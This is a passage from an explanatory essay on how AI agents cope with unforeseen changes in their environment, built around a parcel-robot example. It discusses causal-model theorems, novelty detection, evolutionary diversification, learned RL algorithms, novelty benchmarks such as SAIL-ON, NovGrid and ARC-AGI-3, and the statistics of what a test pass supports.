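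They also prove a converse, that a good causal model is enough to find good policies after a wide range of changes, and for other goals that depend on the same variables. If the robot has learned how crowds, meetings and doors affect one another, it could use that knowledge to guide visitors as well as to carry parcels. Work on robustness could therefore help with new tasks, even if the researchers were not studying them.

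The theorem has conditions, though, and they matter here.

| Condition | What it means for the robot |
|---|---|
| The agent's decision does not influence its reward by changing the environment | The robot's route does not make a corridor more crowded |
| The agent does well after local interventions, or mixtures of them, on every relevant variable | It copes when something changes any influence on its reward, whatever the other variables are |
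| The reward function is known and stays the same | A parcel is always worth the same |
| The best decision depends on the environment | No corridor is best in every version of the building |

The proof covers almost all decision problems that meet these conditions, except finely balanced cases. If the agent is good but not perfect, its model is approximate, and for small losses the possible error grows in proportion to the loss. Richens and Everitt expect that the first condition could be relaxed, because it mainly simplifies the proofs.

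The condition on interventions matters most for the gate. The theorem assumes an agent that already copes with changes to all the relevant variables and shows what such an agent must know. It does not explain how an agent comes to cope with them, and Richens and Everitt stress that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data leave the causes ambiguous. They also say that adding or removing variables is not naturally an intervention. A robot could therefore have a perfect causal model of the old building without having a variable for a gate.

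Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that pursue sequences of goals. In this result the agent's actions do affect the environment. If the agent can achieve sequences of up to *n* goals with a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best possible agent, then an observer can recover each transition probability P from its policy with an error of at most

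√(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

With 101 goals and a relative failure rate of 10 per cent, the error for an event with probability 0.2 is at most 0.06. For a trap with probability 0.001, the error is at most about 0.005, nearly five times the probability itself, so the theorem does not guarantee that this agent has learned that the trap exists. The theorem also assumes that transition probabilities never change and that the agent can reach every state from every other, which excludes new gates and permanent traps.

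Together these results make a good case that competence over a broad family requires general knowledge, and that different kinds of training may lead to the same knowledge. They give less reason to expect competence to extend to variables outside the family.

### Reacting to novelty without naming it

An agent might not need a model of the gate if it can notice that something is unusual and retreat. Suppose the robot has a camera pointed at the entrance to the long corridor, and a detector that sends it back to its dock when the picture looks unfamiliar. The detector sends it back on 5 per cent of normal trips and 80 per cent of trips with a gate. Returning to the dock earns 0.

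A false alarm loses the 4 that the robot would have earned, so on a normal trip the detector loses an average of 0.05 × 4, or 0.2. On a gated trip it saves an average of 0.8 × 50, or 40. If *g* is the share of trips that are gated, the detector pays when

40*g* > 0.2(1 − *g*),

which means that *g* must be above about 0.5 per cent, or one trip in 201.

| Share of trips with a gate | Average reward without detector | Average reward with detector |
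|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| 0.1% | 3.95 | 3.79 |
| 1% | 3.46 | 3.66 |
| 5% | 1.30 | 3.11 |

The maker has no records from which to estimate *g*, the same probability that Knight's manufacturer lacked. But she only has to judge whether *g* is above or below 0.5 per cent. This threshold falls as the loss grows, from 4.8 per cent for a loss of 5 to 0.05 per cent for a loss of 500. If she thinks an unknown change could be disastrous, she has a reason to install the detector even if such changes are very rare.

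The 80 per cent is a harder problem. She can measure false alarms on ordinary trips, but not how often the detector will catch a change nobody has imagined. Testing it on gates would only show how well it detects gates. A thin wire across the corridor might trap the robot just as effectively and look almost normal to the camera.

Researchers have studied detectors of this kind under the name open-set recognition. An ordinary image classifier has to choose one of its known categories, whereas an open-set classifier can also reject an image as belonging to none of them. Lehman and colleagues say this work addresses unknown unknowns more directly than most, but object that it leaves open how to respond. They mention two sights that have confused self-driving cars, a trailer carrying traffic lights and a plastic bag blowing about. The right response to both is to drive on, but another unusual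 object might require the car to brake. The degree of unfamiliarity does not determine whether to brake, because the right response depends on what will happen next.

The robot's detector is useful because returning to the dock takes little effort and is nearly always safe. Where such a retreat exists, general caution can help with changes that nobody has named. A car in the fast lane of a motorway has no such retreat, since stopping there may be the most dangerous thing it could do.

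### Evolution's way of handling surprises

Lehman and colleagues think biological evolution handles surprises better than anticipate-and-train because it does not depend on forecasts. Evolution produces a varied stock of solutions that later events cull, an approach they call diversify-and-filter. They attribute the robustness of living things to four factors.

1. Lineages have to persist over very long periods, with no fixed horizon after which failure stops counting.
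2. Organisms keep diversifying, so at any time life has many different ways of surviving.
3. Each species' adaptations create new situations for other species, which test them in ways that none could have anticipated.
4. Evolution can revise any part of an organism, including the brain and the way it learns.

A fleet of robots can imitate part of this. Suppose *p* is 0.4 and the maker sends 90 robots down the long corridor and 10 down the short one. Together they earn 380 per round, compared with 400 if all used the long corridor. The owner then installs a gate in the long corridor that destroys robots. A fleet that used only that corridor would be gone after one round. In the mixed fleet, 10 robots survive even if the maker never thought of a gate, and she can copy their policy into new machines.

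This is an advantage over every method that starts from a list of dangers. But it depends on the fleet including a policy that happens to suit the new world, and too much filtering removes the variety this requires. If gates appeared in both corridors, only robots that stayed at the dock would survive. Those robots earn no reward in normal times, so a filter based on present reward would have removed them long before.

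The main evidence that evolution produces robust individuals comes from invasive species. In the late 1980s, zebra mussels travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes of North America in the ballast tanks of ships. They spread quickly, outcompeted native species and clogged water pipes. Lehman and colleagues compare the mussels' success to a driving policy trained only in the United States that works immediately in Britain.

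The comparison is vulnerable to survivorship bias. People notice the species that take over a lake and overlook those that die in the ballast tank or soon after arrival. To judge how robust organisms are in general, we would need to know how many species made such journeys and failed, which Lehman and colleagues do not report. The new home may also have resembled the old one in the ways that matter for a mussel's survival.

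Long survival has the same problem. Suppose 1,000 lineages face a series of disasters, and each lineage has a one-half chance of surviving each disaster, purely by luck. After five disasters, about 31 lineages remain, but each still has only a one-half chance of surviving the next. Showing that filtering selects for robustness would require evidence that long-surviving lineages survive new kinds of disaster more often than new ones do. Lehman and colleagues appeal to the idea that a long-tested solution is likely to last longer than an untested one. They also mention the trilobites, which flourished for over 200 million years before they went extinct.

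A lineage can be robust even when the individuals in it are not. Lehman and colleagues say that evolution as a whole would probably survive a nuclear war, but that would not help most of the organisms alive at the time. The maker of the mixed fleet still has a business after the gate appears, but the owners of 90 robots have lost them. For a product that many people depend on, or a single power station, the survival of a few variants elsewhere may be irrelevant.

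The best reply is that filtering lineages can produce cautious individuals. Mice fear open spaces, and toads avoid large moving things. These responses protect against broad classes of danger without identifying the specific danger. In the robot's terms, evolution has set the detector's threshold without anyone estimating *g*, because animals with a badly set threshold tended to die. However, the threshold reflects past dangers, and setting it took many deaths.

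The amount of computation required is therefore a serious obstacle. Clune regards evolution as proof that an unintelligent process can produce general intelligence, but he describes the computation it required as "unfathomable" and leaves open whether an abstraction that needs less computation would work. Ordinary evolutionary algorithms do not provide such an abstraction because, according to Lehman and colleagues, their populations usually converge quickly on similar solutions. Artificial life, which simulates worlds of competing creatures, has not yet produced evolution that keeps producing novelty for long. Lehman and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether such worlds produce robustness to the unknown.

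Their most practical suggestion is to train many different policies on ordinary tasks and discard those that fail unusual test cases written by people or language models. This might well produce better agents, but it gives up some of what made evolution attractive, because the policies are again selected using situations that a person or model anticipated. Selecting them by how they handle real events would avoid this, but it would also cause real accidents.

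### Searching for the learning algorithm itself

Clune's alternative to the manual approach is an algorithm that produces intelligence by searching for its parts. It would automate the design of networks, the design of learning algorithms and the creation of environments to learn in. He expected creating the environments to be the hardest. The search would test the parts in combination, which addresses his worry about fitting them together.

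Researchers have since made progress on algorithms that are themselves learned. DiscoRL, a Google DeepMind system, learns the rule for updating an agent's policy, which researchers normally write by hand. According to *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, the discovered rule matches or beats rules designed by people on several collections of games. Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, suggest that automated methods may come to lead the design of reinforcement learning algorithms. The area is young, and Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, complain of a severe lack of comparisons between methods.

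Searching for a learning rule takes a lot of experience. *GREMLIN* (2026) puts the experience needed for one DiscoRL rule at roughly 34.2 billion steps across 57 Atari games. Its own search, which trains on randomly generated environments, used 224.8 million steps, although its agents were smaller than DiscoRL's and received short lists of numbers instead of images. For evaluation, *GREMLIN* freezes each learned rule and uses it to train new agents. A frozen rule may be much better than a handmade one, but it no longer changes when the world does, so it has only part of the flexibility in Lehman and colleagues' fourth factor.

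Agents that rewrite their own code come closer. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of coding agents, lets selected ones modify themselves and adds promising results to the archive. The agents cannot change how the system maintains the archive or chooses which agents to modify. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that newer systems also let agents edit the procedure that modifies them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another variant, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by scoring whole clades, the biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants. This is a step towards judging lineages as evolution does, but the score still comes from tests that the researchers selected.

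### Models that succeeded without the settings

Foundation models, large networks trained on very broad data, complicate both sides of the argument. Most language models are trained to predict text and then trained further, often on human ratings. Lehman and colleagues observe that meta-learning and continual learning play little part in this training, apart from the in-context learning that emerges on its own. So the most widely useful AI systems did not come from solving each setting and combining the solutions, which counts against the building-blocks plan.

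The success of models trained on a closed-world objective is also some evidence against Lehman and colleagues' argument. If such an objective ruled out competence in an open world, these models should be much less useful than they are. Lehman and colleagues reply that very broad data can cover most everyday situations, and that the missing ability would show up in the remaining failures. They admit that these failures keep changing, so a list of what models got wrong in 2024 is weak evidence about later models.

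Training on broad data may also let a system handle changes its designer did not foresee. The designer of a robot controlled by a language model may never have thought of a gate in the long corridor, but the model was probably trained on text about gates, traps and locked doors. If the robot's camera shows bars across the corridor, the model may work out what they do and choose another route. The possibilities it can consider come from what millions of people have written, as well as from the designer. A mechanism that nobody had described would still be new to the model, though it might be able to reason about the mechanism from its parts.

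The usual way to use human ratings is to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. Lehman and colleagues point out that an original solution may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data, so the reward model might score it badly even when it is correct. They propose testing reward models on unusual but objectively correct solutions. If reward models do score these badly, training could discourage the kind of answer that a new situation requires.

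## How to test an agent on change its designers did not specify

A test can show how an agent handles changes that its developers did not specify, but it cannot sample changes that nobody has thought of, because someone has to devise the test. For example, someone has to write the unusual but correct answers used to test a reward model. Similarly, if a tester installs a gate in a corridor to see how a robot responds, the gate may be new to the robot and unforeseen by its developers, but the tester has already thought of it.

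*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues, 2020) similarly argues that any theory that works by generating novelties must be incomplete, because a defined set of worlds and transformations is itself a closed world. Its own theory only provides a way to judge whether a given change is novel, much as one can use an equation to check whether a point lies on a curve without drawing the curve. This keeps the definition open, but a tester still needs actual changes to apply it to.

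A tester could wait for unplanned changes to happen. Suppose the maker of a robot that works in a building freezes a copy of its policy in January, records everything that happens to the building during the year, and replays those events to the frozen copy in a simulator in December. Nobody would have chosen the changes in that test, but one building may undergo only a few important changes a year, and the simulator has to be able to reproduce them. It is quicker to have people invent changes and hide them from the developers.

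### The procedure and a list of things to change

A basic test of this kind has four steps.

1. People who do not build the agent write the changes and keep them secret.
2. They choose what kind of thing will change, such as an object or another agent's goals.
3. The agent works normally until its performance is steady. The testers then make the change without telling it.
4. They measure how far performance drops, how long it takes to recover and where it settles.

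The US military research agency DARPA organised a programme called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) around the first two steps. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) describes how some groups built generators of novelty, while others built agents that had to detect, characterise and accommodate it. A working group sorted novelties into eight levels, which the examples below apply to the robot's building.

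| Level | Possible change in the robot's building |
|---|---|
| Objects | A gate appears in the long corridor |
| Agents | Another company's robots start using the building |
| Actions | The cleaning machine starts parking at the junction |
| Relations | The office that receives parcels moves next to the dock |
| Interactions | A door now opens only when two robots arrive together |
| Environments | Every floor becomes slippery |
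| Goals | The cleaning machine starts trying to block the robot |
| Events | A power cut shuts all the doors |

*A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) explains that the programme's name for this list, "hierarchy", is historical and implies no ranking. Each level can produce both easy and hard novelties. According to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023), the programme's grades of easy, medium and hard refer to how difficult a novelty is to accommodate.

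Researchers have applied such changes in several kinds of world. *NovPhy* (2023) uses the eight levels to design tests of physical reasoning, and *NovGrid* (2022) cites earlier simulators that generate novelties in Monopoly and in games like Angry Birds. These worlds are small and well defined, so the changes are easy to control, but the worlds differ greatly from a city street.

A list of levels helps testers avoid writing the same kind of change repeatedly, but *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) concedes that the list does not necessarily cover every possible novelty. Publishing the list also weakens the secrecy that the first step is meant to provide, because developers can then prepare for all eight kinds of change without seeing any of the tests.

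### New values and new factors

How new a change is to an agent depends on what varied during its training. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a test as a collection of MDPs, each with its own *context*. The context determines everything about an MDP except which actions the agent can take. The agent trains on some contexts and is tested on others. "Zero-shot" means it gets no training in the test contexts and no data from them.

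In one of their examples, an agent trains in simulations where either friction or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while the other stays at 1. The first three rows below follow their classification, and the last adds a different kind of change.

| Test | Friction | Gravity | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 0.7 | 1 | At most the exact value |
| Combinatorial interpolation | 0.5 | 0.5 | The combination |
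| Extrapolation | 1.1 | 1.5 | Values outside both ranges |
| Held-out factor | 1 | 1 | A side wind, which training never included |

The first three tests hold out values of factors that the agent has already seen vary. The fourth test holds out an entire factor, the side wind, and nothing in training gave the agent a reason to prepare for it. A developer can truthfully describe all four as "unseen environments". For example, in Procgen, a set of simple video games, agents usually train on 200 levels and then face levels from the game's full range, which are new but generated by the same program.

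Tests with held-out factors also cover some kinds of change more than others. Kirk and colleagues found that benchmarks that train an agent in a single context and test it in many focus on visual changes, such as different colours or camera angles. Of the 55 environments in their survey, 76 per cent could vary the starting state and 53 per cent what the agent sees, but only 35 per cent could vary the dynamics, meaning how the world responds to actions. They explain that redrawing a scene or rearranging its objects is easier than building a simulator with adjustable dynamics. These counts date from 2021, but if the pattern persists, changes like the gate, which cannot be seen from the dock but alters what happens next, are among those researchers test least.

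Kirk and colleagues also point out that a designer can easily create contexts in which generalisation is impossible without strong knowledge of the new contexts. The robot's building is an example. A gate in the long corridor and a gate in the short corridor look the same from the dock, so no policy can avoid both gates on the first trip and still deliver parcels. A tester who scores only that trip is mostly measuring luck, so she has to give the robot a chance to learn.

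### Changes that make no difference

A tester may learn nothing from a change even if it is new. Boult and colleagues distinguish between novelty in the world, novelty in what reaches the agent's sensors, and novelty that the agent recognises. The gate is a world novelty as soon as the owner installs it, but a robot at the dock cannot perceive it. A camera fault makes the picture new although the building is the same. Boult and colleagues then use regret to measure whether a novelty affects the task.

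One test used CartPole, a standard exercise in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent did not learn, but simulated the effect of each push before choosing one. Changing gravity or the strength of the push within reasonable limits did not hurt its performance, even though its simulations were now wrong. A steady sideways force lowered its performance because it changed which way the agent should push. Once that force was stronger than the agent's push, the pole fell whatever the agent did.

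A useful test change lies between these extremes. Suppose the obstruction probability *p* is 0.2 in one building, so the robot uses the short corridor. Installing a gate in the long corridor then has no effect, and the robot passes the test without adapting. In a second building, where *p* is 0.4, the robot uses the long corridor, so after the gate is installed it loses 50 on each trip, while the best policy would earn 2. The unchanged policy's regret is 0 per trip in the first building and 52 in the second. If a tester reports this regret alongside the agent's score, readers can see whether the agent had anything to adapt to.

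### Drop, recovery and final level

Suppose *p* stays at 0.4 and the gate appears after 1,000 ordinary trips. The table compares four robots over the next 100 trips. The second robot averages all its results from the long corridor and leaves when the average falls below the short corridor's known expected reward of 2.

| Robot | Drop on first gated trip | Trips into the gate | Final level per trip | Expected total over 100 trips |
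|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its policy | 54 | 100 | −50 | −5,000 |
| Averages all past results | 54 | 39 | 2 | −1,828 |
| Leaves a corridor after any loss above 10 | 54 | 1 | 2 | 148 |
| Never leaves the dock | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that never delivers a parcel ranks best if we measure only the drop in performance, because it has no performance to lose. Kirk and colleagues see the same weakness in the generalisation gap, a common measure that subtracts test performance from training performance. An agent that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero. Measuring only the final level leaves out the losses before a robot settles. The second and third robots both settle at 2, but one loses nearly 2,000 more before it gets there. The final level should also be compared with 2, the best now possible, rather than with the 4 that the robots earned before the gate.

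Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, ran tests like this on agents that kept learning. Some took place in NovGrid, a grid world where an agent must reach a goal, perhaps by fetching a key or going round a pool of lava. Partway through a run, the program changes a rule without notice. Balloch sorts the changes by their effect on the best solution. A barrier makes it longer, a shortcut makes it shorter, and a delta changes it but keeps its length about the same.

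The way an agent explores can greatly affect how fast it recovers from a change. One experiment compared eleven variants of PPO, a standard learning algorithm, that explored in different ways. When a different key began to open the door, plain PPO needed an average of 1.5 million steps to reach 95 per cent of the best performance, while a variant that adds random noise to the network's weights needed 0.97 million. When harmless lava became deadly, a variant that rewards varied experience needed 0.9 million steps, but one that rewards curiosity about the effects of the agent's own actions needed 7.6 million. These averages exclude runs that never recovered, so a reader also needs to know how many runs recovered.

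A second experiment compared plain PPO with two agents that learn a model of the world and practise in it. DreamerV2 uses a neural network as its model. WorldCloner, Balloch's system, uses explicit rules and revises a rule when events contradict it. The table gives the number of steps each needed to recover, averaged over three runs.

| Change | PPO | DreamerV2 | WorldCloner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door | 2,250,000 | 530,000 | 980,000 |
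| Deadly lava becomes safe | 139,000 | never | 83,000 |
| Safe lava becomes deadly | 2,080,000 | 1,050,000 | 1,070,000 |

DreamerV2 did not find the new shortcut in 2.5 million steps. Its old route still worked, and its model kept predicting that the lava was deadly, so the agent never collected the evidence that would have corrected the model.

The shortcut also exposes a weakness in measuring recovery time. In this experiment, the old route scored about 0.97 and the shortcut 0.99, so an agent that never noticed the shortcut was already at 98 per cent of the best score. In the first experiment, where the recovery threshold was 95 per cent, six of the eleven variants had the same recovery time for this change, about 20,500 steps, with no variation between runs. Two of the six did not reliably find the shortcut, so they were probably counted as recovered without having discovered it. A test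 of whether agents notice new opportunities needs to check directly whether they use them.

A second key that opens the door is a new mechanism to an agent that has practised with only one key, but it was one of eleven changes Balloch had prepared in advance. He also kept the number of actions and the format of the observations the same throughout, and he leaves gradual change and changes in other agents' behaviour for later work.

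### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs tests of general intelligence for AI, went much further in making each task unfamiliar. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small games that the foundation's studio designed. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to reply.

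The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and relied on basic ideas such as objects, gravity and inside versus outside. To check for novelty, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than the two separate solutions combined. For example, games with separate solutions of 400 and 600 lines would fail the check if a 500-line program solved both. Of the 135 games, 110 are private, and the foundation deliberately made these different from the public ones.

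Ten members of the public tried each game. The foundation reports that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, meaning that for each game, at least two of the ten finished every level the first time they played it. This does not mean that a typical person solves them all.

Scores depend on efficiency as well as success. For each level, the foundation divides a human baseline number of actions by the number the model used and squares the result. A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1 per cent for that level. If it finished every level of every game with five times the baseline number of actions, it would score 4 per cent overall. A low score therefore does not always mean that the model failed to finish the levels.

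At the benchmark's release in March 2026, the highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. Models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.10 and 0.40 per cent.

These scores apply to the models of March 2026 and do not show what later models will be unable to do. Language models made little progress for years on the foundation's first benchmark, a set of static puzzles from 2019, until OpenAI released o1 and o3, which work through a problem before answering and began to do better.

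A result can also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the task and may manage what the model remembers. In early tests for *ARC-AGI-3*, researchers built harnesses with access to only three public games. One of these harnesses raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of another game, but left it at 0 on a different game. The foundation therefore used no harness for its official scores at release. Anyone who uses one should test it on several kinds of task before relying on it.

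The foundation believes that models had trained heavily on material resembling its two earlier benchmarks. It cites a Google model that used the correct code for the puzzles' colours although the prompt had not supplied it. The format of the new games is public, so developers could train models on similar games without seeing the private ones, and no one could tell from a score alone whether they did.

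Even a perfect score on these games would not show that a model can handle the robot's problem. A player knows from the first screen that everything is new and that it should explore, but the robot has made a thousand uneventful trips when the gate appears and has no cue to start exploring again. The games also pause until the player acts, begin with an easy level that introduces the main idea, and use the same kind of screen and controls throughout. A mistake uses up actions but does no damage outside the game. A closer test would change one rule without warning after a model had mastered a game and played it successfully for a long time.

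### Driving in another country

Lehman and colleagues imagine moving a driving policy from the United States to Britain, a case much closer to ordinary deployment. They find it hard to believe that the policy would work there without further training, although human drivers regularly manage the move. They made this judgment in January 2025 and did not base it on a test.

Moving a self-driving car from the United States to Britain is also an imperfect example of an unforeseen change. Developers know that the British drive on the left, so they could mirror their American recordings before shipping the car. Human drivers also know this before they hire a car at Heathrow, and most have seen traffic in other countries as passengers or on a screen.

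The example is still a useful test of transfer if the tester keeps track of local data. Under the definition in Kirk and colleagues' survey, a zero-shot test allows no local data. Such data can come from recordings used for training, detailed maps, or adjustments that engineers make after trial drives. An announcement by Waymo, Wayve or another self-driving company that its cars work in a new country is therefore weak evidence of zero-shot transfer unless the company reports its use of all three. A car that needed 10,000 hours of British driving may be safe and commercially valuable, but its success is evidence of learning after arrival. The most informative result would be a plot of failures against hours of local data, starting at zero.

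### What a pass supports

Suppose testers draw 300 changes at random from a large collection, and the robot handles all of them. If its true failure rate on that collection is *q*, the probability of 300 successes is (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5 per cent when *q* is about 0.01. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent, meaning that a robot with a higher rate would handle all 300 changes less than one time in twenty.

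Showing that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 changes without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. A single failure among the 300 changes raises the upper bound on the rate from 1 to about 1.6 per cent.

The bound also assumes the draws are independent. Suppose the 300 changes are really 30 mechanisms with ten variations each, such as ten gates of different colours, and the robot handles either all the variations of a mechanism or none. The testers then have only 30 independent results, and the bound is about 9.5 per cent. Testers who generate thousands of levels from a few mechanisms can therefore greatly overestimate how much evidence they have.

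The most important assumption is that the changes the robot meets in deployment follow the same distribution as the ones the testers drew. Let *s* be the share of real changes whose kinds are missing from the collection. The test gives no information about these, so the robot could fail on all of them, and its overall failure rate could be as high as 0.01(1 − *s*) + *s*.

| Share of real changes missing from the collection | Highest overall failure rate consistent with the bound |
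|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 10.9% |
| 50% | 50.5% |

Once *s* passes a few per cent, it matters more than anything the testers measured, and running more tests from the same collection does not reduce it. There is also no sound way to calculate *s* in advance. The maker can estimate it from how often past changes would have been missing from older collections, but that assumes future changes will be missing from the current collection about as often.

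Reusing the test can also weaken the bound. If developers repair every failure and run the same 300 changes again, the second result mainly shows that the repairs worked. The ARC Prize Foundation illustrated this problem by releasing a program that replays recorded human moves and scores 100 per cent on all the foundation's public games. A repaired agent needs a test with new changes, preferably from new testers.

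An agent that keeps learning is harder to test, because the version that passed is not the version in use a month later. Kirk and colleagues observe that developers will probably have to repeat any audit or verification of a model after each update, which is one reason to prefer an agent that performs well without updates. This preference conflicts with the case for continual learning, since a robot that has stopped learning will keep entering the gate. A tester can partly address the problem by testing the whole learning process. She would let many copies run and learn for as long as they will in deployment, introduce a change at a random time in each run, and count how many recover without serious loss. Each run counts as one draw, so 300 draws take 300 long runs.

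Whether a system is safe to deploy also depends on how often it will meet change and how much harm each failure does. Suppose 100 parcel robots each meet ten changes a year and fail on 1 per cent of them. The company could accept the resulting ten or so failures a year if each causes only a small loss and a technician can free the robot. The same failure rate would be unacceptable for cars if each failure were a serious crash. Robots that share a policy might also all fail at once.

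A developer whose test finds no large losses can support a claim such as "This version, with this harness, handled 300 independent changes that an outside team drew from a stated collection, and none caused a loss above 50." To call the system safe, she has to argue separately that the collection resembles what the system will meet, and that any failure outside it will be small enough to survive or slow enough for someone to stop.
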